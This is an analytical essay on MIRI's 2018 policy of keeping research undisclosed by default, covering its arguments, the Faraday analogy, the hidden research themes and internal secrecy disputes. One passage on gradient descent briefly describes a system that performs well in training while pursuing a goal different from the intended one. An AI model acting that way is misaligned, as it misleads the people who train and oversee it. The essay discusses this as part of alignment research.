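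None of this proves that the fear was mistaken in 2018. Soares had allowed that the easiest path to AGI might run through descendants of the deep learning of the time, and said that the danger would then be smaller, but he did not know that things would go this way. Nobody can observe what other laboratories would have done with MIRI's private ideas, since they never received them.

The new programme also gave more grounds for concern than logical induction did. One of its aims was to find new foundations for optimization that could be as broadly applicable as gradient descent, although MIRI was not trying to beat existing methods on speed or efficiency. A working alternative to gradient descent might have greatly interested capabilities researchers. MIRI largely gave up the programme without announcing such an alternative, so the lack of visible harm is weak evidence that success would have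 been harmless.

Alignment and capabilities research may also overlap considerably within deep learning. Tan (2026) guessed that AI companies have a store of alignment research they can never publish because it is too closely tied to capabilities secrets. His example was post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. If he is right, the two are as hard to separate as Soares feared, but the overlap lies in practical knowledge about training large models. Companies would have commercial reasons to protect that knowledge even if it posed no danger.

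## Would researchers think better if nothing had to be published?

MIRI also expected secrecy to speed up its research. Speed mattered because it hoped to have clear concepts ready before anyone built AGI, and Soares thought the policy would bring "a significant net speed-up". This part of his case doesn't depend on whether MIRI's results were dangerous, since finding ideas faster would be useful even if they were all harmless.

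### Ideas that researchers avoid

Many of MIRI's researchers worried that their work might hasten AGI. Checking an idea for this risk takes a lot of thought, and they had usually not done it when the idea was only starting to form. As a result, Soares wrote, many of them, himself included, "flinch away from having insights".

Suppose a researcher at an institute that publishes its work wonders whether a program could search for plans in a new way. If the idea works, it might improve everybody's planning programs, so she will soon have to decide whether it is safe to write up. She finds it easier to think about something else. She drops the idea without ever deciding to, and nobody finds out whether it was dangerous or any good.

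Soares thought researchers were avoiding a large set of ideas, possibly including most of the deep ones MIRI was looking for. Someone who looks only for ideas that are clearly safe to share with everyone also rules out the many that are only probably safe.

His evidence was that researchers at MIRI's closed retreats and in its closed research rooms reported thinking more freely and getting further in their brainstorming.

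Soares said researchers benefited from postponing the safety check even when MIRI later decided that a worry had been paranoid or silly. But the benefit depends on people having the worry, and MIRI encouraged its staff to be cautious. A mathematician who never thinks about hastening AGI would not benefit from the postponement. MIRI could also have reduced the worry by convincing its staff that most of their ideas were harmless, although that would have been reckless if the ideas really were dangerous.

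The argument also supports a less secretive policy than MIRI's. A researcher who wants to think first and worry later needs a private stage before publication. Hubinger had one even though his work was public by default, because he reviewed possible harms before publishing. The 2018 policy went further by requiring no review unless someone wanted to release an idea. That saves effort, and it may reassure a researcher who suspects her colleagues would approve publication too quickly. Soares gave no evidence that this extra reassurance produced better ideas than a private stage alone.

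### Time, attention and the need to justify

Writing papers takes time, and Soares thought MIRI would find important insights sooner if its staff spent less effort explaining them. He also wanted researchers to be able to follow an intuition without having to defend it to a wide audience.

He had found academic papers a poor way to report MIRI's kind of progress. He knew of no venue in AI for a result of the form "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y", and Y usually sounds obvious once someone has said it. He apologized that his own papers explained poorly what he had been confused about. He concluded that readers had not been getting much out of MIRI's papers anyway, because people who had read some of them often deeply misunderstood why MIRI did the research.

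Writing can also be a way of doing research, however. Soares conceded that writing "Logical Induction" left the researchers less confused. An author who has to explain a step to a stranger may discover that she does not understand it herself. MIRI would lose some of this benefit if its researchers no longer had to write for publication.

Suppose one team spends a quarter of its time writing for outsiders and another spends none. Over three years, the first team does 2.25 years of research and the second does 3. But the second team loses this advantage if it spends an extra nine months on a mistaken idea because no outside reader was there to point out a fatal flaw. A theoretical project with few clear tests could easily lose that much time.

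Secrecy might also help people concentrate. Soares wrote that solitary or isolated people had often done early scientific work, perhaps because they could slowly develop their own way of dividing up a problem. A researcher who keeps talking to others has to translate her ideas into their language. He added that people do not realize how much effort they spend imagining how their work will look to others until they spend a long time in a closed room, having promised themselves that nothing said there will get out soon.

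He compared this to "stealth mode", in which a start-up keeps its work secret. Many founders have said that secrecy helped them focus, as did raising money from people other than venture capitalists. The comparison is not very close, because a start-up that hides its product for a year must then sell it and soon learns whether anybody wants it. MIRI had set no date for outsiders to test its ideas.

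Soares wrote that MIRI did not consider focus "a major consideration on its own", so the policy should not be judged on that alone. MIRI was also encouraging its researchers to worry less about a wide audience in their public work. They could get some of the same benefit by publishing rougher papers.

### Faraday's notebooks and Maxwell's equations

Soares also used his comparison with Faraday and Maxwell to support his view that other people would lose little by waiting. He called most of MIRI's research at the time "a form of rambling", at best like Faraday's journal. If Faraday expected someone to distill his ideas into equations, he would not need to press them on anyone in the meantime.

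Faraday published quickly and often, and Soares did not say that he had worked in secret. Faraday did his first important electromagnetic experiments on 3 and 4 September 1821, and showed that a wire carrying a current would circle a magnet. By 12 September he was describing the result in a letter to a Swiss professor. *The Continuity of Scientific Discovery and Its Communication* (Gross, 2009) recounts that he published a paper that year and then two addenda, the second of which corrected his description of the apparatus. He also posted a pocket-sized version of the apparatus to colleagues abroad so that they could see the effect for themselves. André-Marie Ampère demonstrated it to the academy in Paris in December, though he did not accept Faraday's interpretation.

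Publishing so fast caused trouble for Faraday. The paper came out in October, in a journal he was looking after while its editor was away. According to James, in *Frank James on Davy, Faraday, and electro-magnetic rotations*, Faraday came back from a holiday to find people saying he had plagiarized William Wollaston, an established chemist.

Faraday nevertheless kept publishing. The Royal Society heard his paper on electromagnetic induction, the production of a current by a changing magnetic field, in November 1831. Its new refereeing procedure delayed the printed version for months, and in January he urged the society's secretary to hurry because he feared French scientists would publish his results first. The paper was the first of thirty he published in the society's journal between 1832 and 1856, according to *The birth of the electric machines* (Al-Khalili, 2015).

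Other people used this work long before Maxwell distilled it. The instrument maker Hippolyte Pixii built a crude generator in 1832, directly from Faraday's ideas, and commercial telegraphs followed within a few years. The paper also contained a mistake. Al-Khalili notes that Faraday got the direction of the induced current wrong in some of his experiments, and that he did not record the correct relation between current, magnetism and motion in his notebook until 26 March 1832, too late to change the text. Heinrich Lenz published a general rule for the direction in 1834, and Franz Neumann put the law of induction into mathematical form in 1845.

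This history is evidence against the claim that outsiders lose little by waiting for the finished theory, which came in 1865. It also makes MIRI's other worry more plausible. If rough results can lead to working machines within a year, a rough result about optimization might help capabilities researchers much sooner than Soares's remarks about Faraday's journal suggest.

Maxwell relied on what Faraday had made public. He went to Faraday's lectures, and he resolved to read no mathematics on electricity until he had read through Faraday's published papers, *Experimental Researches in Electricity*. Longair (2015), in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*, describes several other debts. William Thomson had already begun to put electricity and magnetism into mathematics. Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had measured a constant from which Maxwell calculated the speed of electromagnetic waves,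 which was almost exactly the speed of light. Maxwell's 1865 paper contained 20 equations, and Oliver Heaviside and Heinrich Hertz are usually credited with the short modern form. So the distillation took several people, all of whom needed access to earlier work. Maxwell was a baby when Faraday discovered induction, so Faraday could not have chosen him in advance as someone to tell.

Faraday did keep one important idea secret. In March 1832 he gave the Royal Society a sealed note to lock in its strong box. In the note (*Faraday to John George Children and Sealed Note 12 March 1832*), he proposed that magnetic action takes time to travel and spreads like waves on disturbed water, and that the same theory probably applies to light. He wanted time to test the idea himself around his other duties, and proof of the date in case someone else thought of it. The society opened the note in 1937.

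In 1846 Faraday speculated in public that light might be a disturbance travelling along lines of force. His audience was sceptical, and he still had no mathematical theory. But Maxwell read the published version, and in 1865 he called it "the same in substance" as his own theory of light. Faraday's half-formed idea helped the person who later made it precise, while the sealed note lay in the strong box for 105 years.

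Some of the history supports Soares. In his papers, Faraday rearranged the experiments from his notebooks to make them easier to follow. Maxwell also thought Faraday benefited from less pressure to justify himself in the usual way. In a passage quoted in Science 2.0's *Maxwell and Faraday*, he wrote that it was perhaps good for science that Faraday was not a professional mathematician, because he felt no need to force his results into a mathematical mould. But Faraday had this freedom while publishing constantly. He wrote his thoughts privately and published selected results soon afterwards, as most scientists do.

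Soares also mentioned Archimedes, who used some of the ideas of calculus thousands of years before people could easily teach it to one another. This example is less reassuring for someone who needs results soon, because it shows that a long time can pass before anyone distills an insight.

### How good was the evidence?

The only direct evidence that secrecy helped MIRI's researchers is what they said about it. Their reports have some value, since people often know when they are holding back. But the researchers knew which sessions were closed and why, and may have expected to think better in them. A retreat also takes people away from email and gives them days to discuss one subject with colleagues, which could improve brainstorming even if everything were published. Soares did not describe any open retreats for comparison, or say how many people took part, how many ideas they had, or how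 many of those proved useful. Feeling free to think also doesn't guarantee better ideas, and a group that outsiders can't criticize might well feel free while making more mistakes.

MIRI could have tested the claim and published the numerical results without revealing any research. It could have run open and closed sessions of the same length, with the same people in the same place, and assigned topics to them at random. Participants would have written down their ideas and marked any they would have kept to themselves in an open session. Some months later, colleagues would have rated each idea without knowing which session it came from.

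This test would still have been limited, because participants would have known whether a session was closed and MIRI's staff was too small to detect anything but a large effect. It also would not have measured the effects of working for several years without outside readers. To measure those, MIRI would have needed to record how many hours its researchers spent on writing and on safety reviews, and how long each mistaken line of work lasted before someone found the flaw. MIRI could then have judged whether the policy saved more time than it wasted.

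### The costs MIRI expected

Soares set out the policy's drawbacks as a list of five costs.

| Cost | What MIRI would lose | What Soares expected |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | Chances to attract researchers and try out working with them | MIRI would work hard to offset some of the loss |
| Helping others | The progress outside researchers could make with MIRI's insights | Not very worried |
| Feedback | Ideas and criticism from visitors and researchers elsewhere | Probably paid in full |
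| Funding | Donors' ability to see whether the work deserved support | Probably paid in full |
| Overhead | Time and goodwill spent on keeping secrets | Probably paid in full |

MIRI could do most about recruiting, because it could meet people in person. It ran four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. It also took on 6 interns and 30 fellows in the summer of 2018. Soares wrote that the programmers MIRI wanted did not need a doctorate or any research experience. An employer can judge a programmer reasonably well without publishing anything for her to read.

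MIRI thought it could accept these drawbacks in 2018 because money was less scarce than before and outreach mattered less to it. Soares dated the change in outreach to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers discussed safety. He believed that a large majority of the world's research activity motivated by concern about AGI now consisted of attempts to influence or build the field. Other people could do that work while MIRI worked directly on the technical problem.

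This explains how MIRI could keep operating while publishing less. It does not make up for the lost feedback, because a researcher cannot learn from donations that her idea is wrong. Soares expected MIRI to bear the full loss and still benefit overall, but he did not estimate the loss or the benefit.

### The first discussion on LessWrong

Bensinger's link post drew twelve comments from eight people on LessWrong. Ben Pace wrote four of them. He was interested in the value of a long-term commitment to keep research in a contained environment. He found many of the arguments straightforward, such as the difficulty of turning early research into papers. The argument about researchers' inhibitions surprised him more, and he asked whether it matched other people's experience.

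That argument holds only if researchers trust that their work will stay private. A researcher who expects her institute to open its files next spring has nearly as much reason to avoid a worrying idea as she would if it published immediately.

David Manheim replied that the argument "very much resonates with me", because biosecurity has a similar problem. People who work on preventing biological attacks do not want to discuss their work in public, because that might give attackers ideas. He wrote that keeping a wall between what one thinks about and what one discusses is a real burden. His reply is independent support for the claim that this burden exists, but secrecy can cause it as well as relieve it. MIRI's policy allowed researchers to speak more freely to colleagues but required them to be more careful with everyone else.

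Pace thought the policy very bad for outreach and for building a field of alignment research, but sensible for an organization focused entirely on research progress. In another comment, probably from early 2019, he gave the argument about focus much more weight than Soares had. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone from 1945 to 1948 and believed this had taught him to ask his own questions instead of accepting what everyone else took for granted. Pace now found MIRI's decision "quite sensible" and the passage on focus "trivially correct". But Grothendieck is one very successful case, and people who worked alone and achieved nothing are seldom quoted. In the same passage, Grothendieck describes how other mathematicians welcomed him after those three years.

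Other commenters considered what outsiders would lose. A student who posts as TurnTrout planned a dissertation on ways to limit what an AI agent does, and said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had. He still understood MIRI's reasons and thought the policy might be beneficial. John_Maxwell described a NASA practice of having three independent teams write the same software, so that a majority vote can override one team's bug. He suggested that several AI safety teams could catch one another's fatal flaws in the same way. Secrecy would help keep such teams independent, but they would eventually have to share their work to compare it.

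John_Maxwell also argued that MIRI was confusing itself by using "optimization" for two things that had little in common. In machine learning, the word nearly always means finding the highest or lowest value of a mathematical function. MIRI also used it for an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. Soares had named "optimization" as a concept he was still confused about, so the criticism addressed a point on which he wanted to make progress.

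Charlie Steiner tried to imagine an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent, and doubted that any system able to recognize cats could be simple enough for people to understand. In the copy of the thread that Bensinger linked to, he ended by admitting that he did not know what "designed for transparency and alignability" meant in practice. Neither Soares nor Bensinger replied in the thread.

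## What is known about the undisclosed research?

MIRI's 2018 announcement named some broad themes of the undisclosed research, the people whose ideas it grew out of, and the tools the researchers used, but included no designs, code or results. MIRI's staff later added a few remarks about their own work, and people outside MIRI have guessed at the rest.

According to Soares, who wrote the announcement with help from several colleagues, the themes of the new work included:

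- new low-level foundations for optimization, designed from the start for transparency and alignment, as an alternative to gradient descent
- parts of cognition that can be "very transparent as cognition"
- experiments with alignment problems deeper than any that people had previously put into a computational environment

He listed these as only "some" of the themes, so there may have been others. The first seems to have mattered most to him. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported that the project had largely failed. In it, he described the private research he had been most excited about as an attempt to find practical foundations for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent. MIRI added that the directions it began in 2017 had been its largest focus over the previous few years.

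### What MIRI wanted to replace

Suppose a program uses gradient descent to learn what a courier charges. It predicts the price in dollars by multiplying a parcel's weight in kilograms by one adjustable number, *w*, which starts at 3. For a 2 kg parcel that really costs $10, it predicts $6. The usual measure of the error is the square of the difference, which is 16.

The training procedure then calculates how fast the squared error changes as *w* changes. This rate is 2 × (prediction − price) × weight, or 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16. The minus sign means that raising *w* will reduce the error. The procedure multiplies the rate by a small step size, say 0.05, and subtracts the result from *w*, which raises *w* from 3 to 3.8. The program now predicts $7.60, and the squared error has fallen to 5.76. A second step raises *w* to 4.28, and after enough steps it settles at 5.

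Anyone can read this result, because 5 means five dollars a kilogram. But suppose the program multiplies the weight by two adjustable numbers, *a* and *b*. It gets the right price if *a* is 1 and *b* is 5, but also if *a* is −10 and *b* is −0.5, so neither number means anything on its own. A large network has millions or billions of numbers that depend on one another like this, so an engineer can print out every one of them and still not know how the network reaches its answers.

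A low error also doesn't show which rule a program has learned. If every parcel in the training data weighs 2 kg, a more flexible program could learn to charge either $5 per kilogram or a flat $10 without making a mistake. The difference appears only when someone sends a parcel of another weight, such as 10 kg, which costs $50 under the first rule and $10 under the second. Soares feared a similar problem on a much larger scale, where a system does well in training but turns out to have been pursuing a different goal from the one intended.

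Soares did not say what MIRI's alternative looked like, but his description implies that it would have to work on a very wide range of problems, as gradient descent does, although it could be slower and harder to use. A transparent method that works only on a narrow task, such as looking up a courier's prices in a printed list, would not be enough.

People would also have to be able to say what each part of the finished system does. In its fundraiser, MIRI (2017) said developers should know how their system breaks a problem into pieces, which parts work on which pieces, and how the parts interact. MIRI compared this to well-built secure software, where a security expert can explain simply why there are no unforeseen weaknesses.

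MIRI also wanted developers to change a system only in ways that kept such an account possible. This severely restricts a system that learns, because learning consists of changes. If a training step made the courier program more accurate but turned two readable parts into one unreadable part, the developers would have to reject that step, whereas ordinary gradient descent accepts any step that reduces the error.

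Soares gave one example of a question the work might help answer: is there a way to limit how much optimization happens inside an optimizer, with no loopholes? A limit on running time would leave a loophole, because a program could have another program do the searching.

Nate Soares knew that many attempts at new foundations would be "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed" but thought MIRI's had a chance. Readers could not check this without the technical details. He thought the attempt was worth making because MIRI expected an AGI built on the principles of 2018 to be too opaque to align in practice, even if researchers made great progress on making such systems more robust.

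### Transparent thinking and deeper experiments

In the second theme, "transparent as cognition" presumably means that an engineer could follow a system's thinking as well as its calculations. An engineer can inspect all the arithmetic in a neural network, but usually cannot point to the part where the network makes a plan or say which alternatives it rejected.

Older AI programs were often transparent in this way. Programmers wrote their rules and symbols by hand, an approach now called "good old-fashioned AI", and a reader could follow a program's reasoning line by line. But nobody could write enough rules to recognize a cat. Soares said that MIRI was not going back to this approach and did not want to ignore "subsymbolic" cognition, meaning processing below the level of words and concepts, as in a neural network. He gave no example of a part of cognition that MIRI had made transparent.

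He also said little about the experiments. MIRI was building software to test its researchers' intuitions, along with infrastructure to repeat such tests quickly, but he did not name any of the alignment problems. A made-up example would be a small simulated world in which a program must decide whether to hand control to another program that it can inspect but not fully predict. Such an experiment can show that a plausible idea fails, which is hard to discover by argument alone.

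### Why write it in Haskell?

Soares wrote that all the new approaches used high-level theoretical abstractions so that MIRI could reason coherently about the systems it built. In practice, this meant writing much of the code in Haskell and often thinking about it in terms of type theory.

Haskell is a functional programming language. Programmers build Haskell programs mainly out of mathematical functions, which always give the same output for the same input, so they can reason about one piece without knowing what has happened elsewhere in the program. Each value has a type, such as "whole number" or "text", and the compiler, which turns the code into something a computer can run, checks that the types fit together.

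Suppose an engineer wants to prevent a program from carrying out unreviewed plans. She can write a function called `run` that accepts only values of type `ApprovedPlan`, and make passing an ordinary `Plan` through a function called `review` the only way to get an `ApprovedPlan`. If a colleague later tries to run an ordinary plan, the compiler rejects the code before the program can start. The types prevent anyone from skipping the review, but they don't guarantee that the review is any good, since a `review` function that approved everything would pass the same check.

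MIRI (2019) said in its fundraising post that experience with dependent types was also useful. A dependent type can contain a value, such as the length of a list, so the compiler can refuse to match a list of three predictions with a list of four prices. In the most powerful dependent type systems, a type can express a theorem, and a program with that type is a proof of it. Soares had promised new engineers clear feedback on their work, such as whether their code passed the type checker or whether they had a proof, and in such a system the type checker can test both at once.

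This example and the one about the courier illustrate the general ideas and do not describe anything MIRI is known to have built. The choice of Haskell is also weak evidence about the algorithms, because people can use the language for gradient descent as well as for an alternative to it. Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer who joined MIRI in 2018, maintained a Haskell library for automatic differentiation, the technique that computes the gradients used in deep learning.

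In late 2019 Soares described, as an example of progress, noticing that order theory was the right tool for three seemingly unrelated problems, which he did not name. Order theory studies rankings in which some pairs may not be comparable. For example, if one plan is both cheaper and safer than another, it ranks higher, but if it is cheaper and less safe, neither ranks above the other. Soares added "or something along those lines" and called the description extremely abstract, so order theory may have been only an illustration.

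### Where the ideas came from

The directions grew out of separate ideas by Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares, who did not say which idea came from whom. Fallenstein, who had written MIRI's 2014 agenda with Soares, began the predecessor of this work around 2015, about three years before the announcement. MIRI did not know then whether her intuitions were right. At least one direction also drew heavily on alternative approaches Soares was considering in 2015. Some of the ideas were therefore about two years old when MIRI started the programme in 2017.

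He described the new work as "quite contiguous" with agent foundations, and warned that readers who were not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by this either. His description is some of the best evidence of what the research was like. The work involved engineers and experiments, but its purpose was still deconfusion, and MIRI was not trying to build a better tool for existing AI systems.

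It is less clear how the programme fitted MIRI's stated reasons for it. In April 2017 MIRI had wanted to work on ideas relevant to the machine learning of the day. By November 2018 it was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, and Soares wrote that MIRI was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks". According to its *2017 in Review* (2018), MIRI had also cut back its 2016 agenda on aligning machine learning systems, which it had found harder to make progress on than its other agendas, and the researchers working on it had moved to other projects. MIRI may have changed its mind during 2017, or it may have used "machine learning" broadly enough to include new kinds of learning.

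In 2018, none of the people involved expected the research to fail soon, and some hoped it would eventually lead to progress on all the basic problems of aligning an AGI that performs limited tasks.

### The engineers

MIRI began by training software engineers as research engineers in trials in the summer of 2017, and it hired one of them. The first engineers it introduced that December included Liptrap and Nick Tarleton, a former lead architect at the search start-up Quixey.

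Hiring was slow at first. By its November 2018 fundraiser, MIRI (2018) had added two people but still thought it could reach its goal of ten in two years. MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) named three additions for the year: Ben Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Kmett. According to MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018), Payor had spent three years at a software start-up and won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Hiring sped up in 2019, and the new staff included Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked on OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2.

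| Date of report | Research staff added since December 2017 | What MIRI expected next |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 2 | 10 by the end of 2019, "doable (though ambitious)" |
| May 2019 | 3 | Most likely 6–8 by the end of 2019 |
| December 2019 | 8 | A ninth in February 2020, then about ten more by the end of 2021 |

MIRI expected a team of 20 by February 2020, including one person on a six-month trial. Its total spending rose from just under $2.1 million in 2017 to around $6 million in 2019, above the $3.5 million it had forecast.

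These figures cover all research staff, so they do not show how many people worked on the undisclosed programme. The additions in 2018 and 2019 included Kmett, whose main research was separate, and Evan Hubinger, who worked publicly on inner alignment. If the eight are the new arrivals, at most six of them could have worked mainly on the 2017 directions, alongside an unknown number of existing staff.

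Buck Shlegeris, whose arrival MIRI announced in September 2018, gave the plainest description of the day-to-day work. In November 2019 he answered questions from the public on the EA Forum in *I’m Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, speaking for himself and without checking his answers with anyone else at MIRI. He wrote that he divided his time about equally between technical work and recruiting or outreach. Most of the technical work was on the nondisclosed research and involved "thinking about various kinds of math and implementing things related to the math".

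This fits Soares's outline but adds little to it. Shlegeris also did most of the technical interviews for engineers, and his comments on hiring explain part of the delay. He had come to think MIRI should take more time before offering someone a permanent job and start with an internship or trial. MIRI wanted people who would do well where researchers largely directed their own work, and it sometimes hired engineers who knew no Haskell.

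In its review of 2018, MIRI described progress on the new research directions and their infrastructure as steady and significant, but much slower than it would have liked, partly because of the usual difficulties of software development. This at least shows that the programme involved substantial programming.

### Why Kmett needed outsiders

When MIRI (2018) announced Kmett's hiring, it said that his research was independent of the new directions and not part of its core focus. People sometimes take his hiring as a clue to the hidden research anyway, since he was the most famous Haskell programmer MIRI employed. He joined with initial funding from the donor Jaan Tallinn and was building a programming language and infrastructure to make it easier to write very complex programs with known desirable properties.

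About sixteen months later, Kmett explained on LessWrong why he worked "around the edges" of MIRI's research. He looked for obstacles in neighbouring fields that he could remove to make MIRI's work easier. Some of what he wanted to do did not seem to work "behind closed doors" because he needed much more outside feedback, and some of his projects needed more time to develop before they could become anything like a product. Programming languages, for example, need outside users because designers learn a lot from the mistakes those users make.

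Kmett also helped with the private work when a project came close to something he knew about. At other times he suggested another way to look at a problem, or offered a library or an introduction to someone useful. MIRI said his ideas had helped give its engineering projects some practical grounding. He was happy with the arrangement and praised Soares for giving him so much freedom. His account supports Soares's prediction that MIRI would lose useful feedback through secrecy, but also shows that MIRI let at least one person avoid that loss.

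### The promised paper on tiling agents

MIRI said it would publish one result from this period, Soares's solution to the original tiling agents problem. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* says an agent "tiles" if it can create a similar or slightly better version of itself, which can do the same in turn. The problem is how the first agent can trust that its successors will keep goals like its own.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and it wants to hand over to a successor with the same rule and the same axioms. It cannot check every proof the successor will find, so it needs a general principle that whatever the successor proves is true. Because the two share their axioms, this amounts to believing that whatever the agent itself can prove is true. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, rules this out if the axioms are consistent, because the agent can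 then prove "if I can prove this statement, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. It can trust a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor can only trust one that is weaker still, so each generation is worse at reasoning than the last.

Soares had already shown, in a paper introduced in MIRI's *New report* (2014), that certain agents can approve similar successors without running into this kind of trouble if their environment has a particular causal structure. The solution he mentioned in 2018 was meant to appear in a new paper. That November, MIRI wrote in its fundraiser that its recent public results in agent foundations were relatively small compared with "Nate's forthcoming tiling agents paper". In May 2019 MIRI still listed the paper as forthcoming and distinguished it from a result by Sam Eisenstat, which solved a version of the problem for agents that are uncertain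 about mathematics.

The paper is missing from MIRI's lists of notable work for 2019 and 2020, and it does not appear to have been published since. The problem still interests researchers such as Abram Demski, who worked with Soares at MIRI and later recruited volunteers through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, to try to prove new theorems about tiling. Demski may have known how Soares's solution worked, but someone who had read only the published literature would not.

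### Guesses and later disclosures

Outsiders knew so little about the research that their guesses mostly reflect what they already knew about MIRI. In a later LessWrong discussion of how MIRI looked from outside, one commenter knew only that there had been a private agenda involving Haskell programmers, and guessed that it might resemble MIRI's earlier work in modal logic, which deals with statements such as "it is provable that this program will cooperate". The guess is reasonable given MIRI's interest in proofs and types, but it doesn't explain how MIRI hoped to replace gradient descent.

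Another writer interpreted MIRI's overall agenda as an attempt to get new and complicated things right on the first try. Mathematicians can do this by having a computer check a proof, and the writer thought MIRI wanted the same kind of guarantee for plans in the real world. The writer stressed that this was a personal view, not MIRI's. The interpretation would fit a programme built on type theory, but the post contains no information about the private code.

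Former staff have since written publicly about related subjects. In May 2025 Payor published the LessWrong post *Working through a small tiling result*, which the podcast *LessWrong (30+ Karma)* (2025) also carried. The post describes a program that accepts successors it can prove safe. The program cannot prove itself safe, but a small change lets it accept itself. Payor starts from a problem posed by another LessWrong user and does not present the result as part of MIRI's undisclosed research. Kmett founded Positron AI, where he now runs the technical side and works on AI hardware.

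As of 2026, no former employee seems to have published a technical account of the 2017 research directions. Some of the ideas may have appeared in later work without attribution, but readers who never saw the originals could not recognize them.

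## How much did MIRI's researchers keep from one another?

Soares wrote in the 2018 announcement that he wanted researchers to be able to share unfinished ideas inside MIRI before anyone had checked them for danger. About a year earlier, according to a former researcher, MIRI had told its staff not to ask each other what they were working on.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, described the secrecy in a 2021 LessWrong post, *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (the Center for Applied Rationality). She wrote that MIRI became very secretive after its leaders came to expect AGI sooner, around the beginning of 2017. Many researchers had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. Researchers were not supposed to ask one another about their work because, she heard, someone with a secret project might have to admit to having one. Instead, they were supposed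 to discuss their projects with an executive, who could connect people doing similar work.

Taylor left before MIRI announced the nondisclosed-by-default policy in November 2018. Her account describes the earlier secrecy, which MIRI had called temporary, and is not evidence of how MIRI ran the later policy.

Her follow-up post of December 2021, *Occupational Infohazards*, named Soares as the executive and described a stricter rule, under which researchers were not to "talk to each other about research" at all. A ban only on asking questions would still have let researchers tell colleagues about ordinary projects, which the stricter rule would have forbidden.

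Taylor also recalled secrecy about subjects far from engineering. MIRI withheld some mathematics about agents that make threats (extortion) and agents that bind themselves in advance, for example to ignore threats (precommitment). She wrote that MIRI mostly did not specify what harm it expected from releasing this work. Some people also opposed a blog post she wanted to write about when AGI might arrive, arguing that open discussion among people in MIRI's circle would make it come sooner. This is a little odd, since MIRI's own strategy update of April 2017 had publicly discussed its staff's estimates.

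### How Soares remembered it

Soares commented on Taylor's first post but did not discuss the rule. He thought she was "truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalls them", but felt that she had misunderstood him in places, and said the two of them had often miscommunicated before she left.

Soares discussed the rule itself in a reply to her second post. He recalled that various researchers wanted to do some closed research, which led to a long discussion about what they could keep private. A project's leader could keep its results and general direction private, but it was harder to decide whether the list of participants should be private too. If one project named its members, this might be unfair to another that wanted to hide its own, even if nobody knew whether such a project existed. Soares remembered at least one conversation in which he tried to get everyone back to research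 by saying something like "come to me if you're having trouble".

Offering to help researchers is very different from telling them to go through an executive. Taylor answered that even if the idea had come from other researchers, she remembered hearing the rule from MIRI's leadership at a meeting. She said she had thought it bad enough to complain about, and that MIRI might have changed it afterwards. She acknowledged that not everyone remembered such a rule, but said Yudkowsky had not disputed it when they spoke recently.

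The two accounts could both be mostly true. Researchers may have argued about privacy until someone in charge proposed that they stop asking each other and take problems to Soares. He could have seen this as a convenience while Taylor heard it as an order. But both were recalling events from about four years earlier, and their memories of other conversations also differed. Taylor had thought Soares believed that the pieces needed to build AGI were probably already available. Soares said he had only remarked, in exasperation, that for all anyone knew the missing insights were already in the published literature. Taylor corrected her post to say he had not meant that this was likely.

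Another commenter went further and thought Taylor's summaries of what people had said were more likely than not to misstate what they meant. That is a reason for caution about the rule's exact wording, but a weaker reason to doubt that the rule existed, since Taylor remembers objecting to it. An email or minutes from the meeting might show what MIRI told its staff, but not how many people obeyed or whether the rule was still in force when the 2018 policy began.

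### Was there a better rule?

Taylor accepted that some secrecy between coworkers could be reasonable, but objected that this rule protected almost nothing. She thought MIRI could have let people say "I am working on a secret project" without saying which one. She called the actual rule "strictly dominated" by this alternative, meaning that the alternative was at least as good in every respect and better in at least one.

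Suppose Ana and Ben have ordinary projects at a small institute, while Carl and Dora are working together on a secret one. Ana needs a mathematical result that Ben proved last month. Under Taylor's alternative, she asks Ben what he is doing and gets the result. She also asks Carl, who tells her only that his project is secret.

If nobody may ask about a colleague's work, Ana hears about Ben's result only if the executive notices that she needs it. Ben has no secret, but the rule has to cover him as well as Carl, who does, because if only Carl refused to answer questions, his silence would show that he had one. So Ana can't ask Ben about his result, even though neither of them has a secret.

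The table compares these two rules with two more open ones. It uses the stricter version of the rule, in which researchers don't talk about their work outside their own project.

| Rule | What Ana can learn from colleagues | What Ana could leak by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks or tells | Nothing about other projects | Her own work |
| People may say they have a secret project | Ben's work, and that Carl and Dora have secrets | Her own and Ben's work, and the names of people with secrets |
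| The institute also lists each secret project's members | The same, and that Carl and Dora work together | The same, and who works with whom |
| Colleagues share everything | All the research | All the research |

Under all four rules, the executive can know about every project. The first two rules both keep the content of Carl and Dora's project from Ana. They differ in whether she can find out who has a secret and in what she learns about Ben, which is useful to her and harmless.

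Ana might be able to work out the content from the names. If Carl knows a lot about type theory, Dora knows a lot about neural networks, and both stop answering questions in the same week, she might guess that they are combining the two. Taylor had considered this, and replied that anyone hoping to get ideas about AI this way would do better to spend the time reading more AI papers. MIRI had also announced that it had secret projects, so their existence was already known.

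Strictly speaking, though, the argument fails, because the no-asking rule hides names that Taylor's alternative reveals. Those names might be valuable to a spy choosing whose computer to break into. One commenter suggested that if an intelligence agency believed MIRI was a year or two from AGI, it would hack or watch the institute to get everything. The commenter doubted that MIRI could build AGI before a company like DeepMind, especially if its researchers didn't talk to each other. A project leader might also have some personal reason for hiding who was on the team, which was the case Soares remembered people worrying about.

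So Taylor's rule is better only if revealing the names would do less harm than losing conversations between researchers. That seems very likely for a small institute doing mathematics and early software experiments. The names would help only someone already trying to steal the research, whereas losing the conversations would slow everyone's work.

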